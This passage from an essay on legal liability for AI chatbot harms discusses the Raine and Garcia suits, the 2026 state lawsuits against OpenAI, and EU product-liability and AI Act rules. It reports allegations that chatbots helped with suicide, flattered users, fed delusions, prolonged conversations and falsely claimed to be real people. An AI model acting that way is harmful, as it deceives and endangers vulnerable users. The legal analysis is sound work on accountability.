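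OpenAI's points on causation deserve more weight. Years of suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. But under California law, a product doesn't have to be the only cause, just a substantial factor, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Someone already at risk can also be easier to push towards suicide, so the same history could support either side.

Courts have also been reluctant to blame others for a suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI could argue that it had no greater duty than the pastors did. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT helped with the suicide, not just that it failed to intervene.

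The 100 directions to seek help show that a safeguard worked many times, but they also suggest that the system had repeatedly detected the danger. Comparing them with ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide can't settle the matter, because many of those mentions may have been attempts to help, and a single reply that explains a method could matter more than all the referrals.

The case is far from a verdict. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined it with eleven others in February and paused all twelve until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported joining the cases, and the Raines opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August.

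### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The fullest ruling so far came in an earlier case, which Megan Garcia brought in October 2024 against the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that its app was not a product and that the constitutional right to free speech barred her claims. The first argument, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains, is that product liability traditionally covers tangible goods and the chatbot is software.

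Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets by an app maker, she treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, but not where they concerned the "ideas or expressions" in it. She also wrote that the court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

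The distinction goes back to cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The distinction fits chatbots poorly because a developer shapes what its chatbot will say. A plaintiff will therefore do better to attack the lack of any control to prevent Billie's words "I'm REAL", which looks like design, than the words themselves, which look like expression.

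Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as part of a trend in which American courts consider what software does rather than whether it is tangible. But the ruling decided only that the case could continue. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, describe such decisions as only starting to trickle in.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. According to CBS News, they did not disclose the terms. Garcia dropped the case on 15 October 2026 "with prejudice", which means she cannot bring it again. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same way that month.

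Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says that the company hopes to find a buyer under court supervision and will wind down the platform if no suitable one appears. A shutdown would remove a product that did very badly in the tests by Liao and colleagues, but it could also distress attached users, as Soulmate's closure did. The bankruptcy could leave little money for anyone injured later.

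### The lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, assisting with suicide and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

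Functioning as designed is a weak defence against a deception claim. If a company advertises a product to parents as safe for teenagers, the state only has to show that the product doesn't match the advertisement. Internal rules that allowed the harmful replies would make the company's position worse.

Adults with mental illness are suing too. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, is a plaintiff in one of the twelve coordinated cases. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) covers another, in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that the upgrade to GPT-4o caused his mental illness and suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits,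 one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over mental health harms.

In their request for coordination, the plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT's memory, its humanlike manner, its flattery, its tendency to prolong conversations and its availability at any hour. These features mostly worked as intended, which is why the plaintiffs call the design defective. Other users like many of these features, so the cases will probably depend on whether OpenAI could have kept the benefits while reducing the danger.

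OpenAI has other defences that do not depend on the design. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, which would take it outside product liability. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) discusses free speech and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Section 230 fits a chatbot poorly because the company's own model writes the replies.

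As of 25 October 2026, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The nearest comparison is a March 2026 social media verdict in California. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that jurors awarded $6 million to a woman who had used Meta's and Google's apps compulsively as a child. Meta owes 70% of that. The jury held the companies responsible for depression and anxiety, which suggests that a chatbot plaintiff would not need to prove a physical injury.

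Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that the number of chatbot harm suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years, which may delay a verdict.

### European law

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still arguing about. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness, and compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm. That could help someone like Brooks, if a doctor confirmed the harm.

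A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several provisions weaken parts of the functioning-as-designed defence:

- **Misuse.** Courts have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse by children or by someone who is not concentrating.
- **Terms of service.** A maker cannot exclude its liability by contract, though a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault.
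- **Later changes.** A maker generally cannot escape liability because a defect arose after release if it came from an update under the maker's control.
- **Evidence.** A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

The maker still has a defence if the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The Directive also does not cover information as such, like the content of an e-book. A chatbot maker will probably argue that the chatbot's replies are information, which would again raise the question that *Garcia* left unanswered.

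The law only partly accounts for vulnerable users. Courts must consider the needs of the group the maker intended the product for, but the general standard is what the public at large may expect. A company that says its AI companion is for healthy adults could argue that nobody else's needs count. The best reply is that people with dementia or depression are part of the foreseeable public.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so showing that it meant no harm does not alone excuse a company. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

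The categories leave gaps. Wongbandue's impairment after his stroke might count as a disability. His isolation probably would not qualify, since the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. A short crisis in someone with no lasting condition is also hard to fit into the categories, though a separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques might apply.

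Another provision requires developers of "high-risk" systems to consider whether the systems are likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Even after those dates, the duties will not apply to most ordinary companion chatbots, because the high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices.

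The Act gives injured people no right to compensation. A breach of the Act could still help them under the Directive, which lets a court presume that a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered.

### When the defence holds

No product is safe for everyone. Peanuts kill some people, and a sad song may upset someone who is grieving. If makers had to pay whenever a user came to harm, some useful services could not survive. If a free chatbot had a million users, about 88 of them would die by suicide each year at the world's average rate, even if the chatbot had no effect. At $5 million per death, the maker would owe $440 million a year, or $440 per user.

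Something like this happened in the early 1980s, when American parents sued over brain damage that they attributed to the whooping cough vaccine. Two of the three domestic manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Some of the injuries may have had another cause. Berkovic and colleagues (2006) found a genetic mutation linked to severe epilepsy in 11 of 14 people whose brain disease had been blamed on vaccination.

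Congress responded in 1986 by restricting lawsuits against manufacturers and using a tax on each dose to compensate people for recognised injuries, even when the vaccine had functioned as designed. A similar fund might suit rare harms from chatbots. The comparison is limited because some of a vaccine's risk is inseparable from its protection, while a chatbot can cheer up a lonely man without claiming to be a woman waiting in New York.

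Character.AI's bankruptcy gives some support to the worry about losing services. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Lawsuits were therefore probably part of the reason, but the company did not say how large a part.

The law already excludes most of those 88 deaths, because a plaintiff has to show that the product contributed to the death and, in a design case, that the design was at fault. The defence is sound when the maker looked for the people its tests had left out, found no safer design at a reasonable cost, disclosed the remaining risk and acted on reports of harm. A maker that never looked will struggle to show that no better design was possible, and under California's risk-utility test it must prove that its design was worth the risk.

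Suppose a man privately believes that weather forecasts contain orders for him. He asks a chatbot for tomorrow's forecast, gets an accurate one and hurts himself obeying the orders he sees in it. The defence should succeed, because nothing in the conversation revealed the danger and no chatbot that gives forecasts could have avoided it. If he had told the chatbot about the orders and it had helped him decode them, the defence should fail, because the chatbot could have given a safer reply even if it was functioning as designed.
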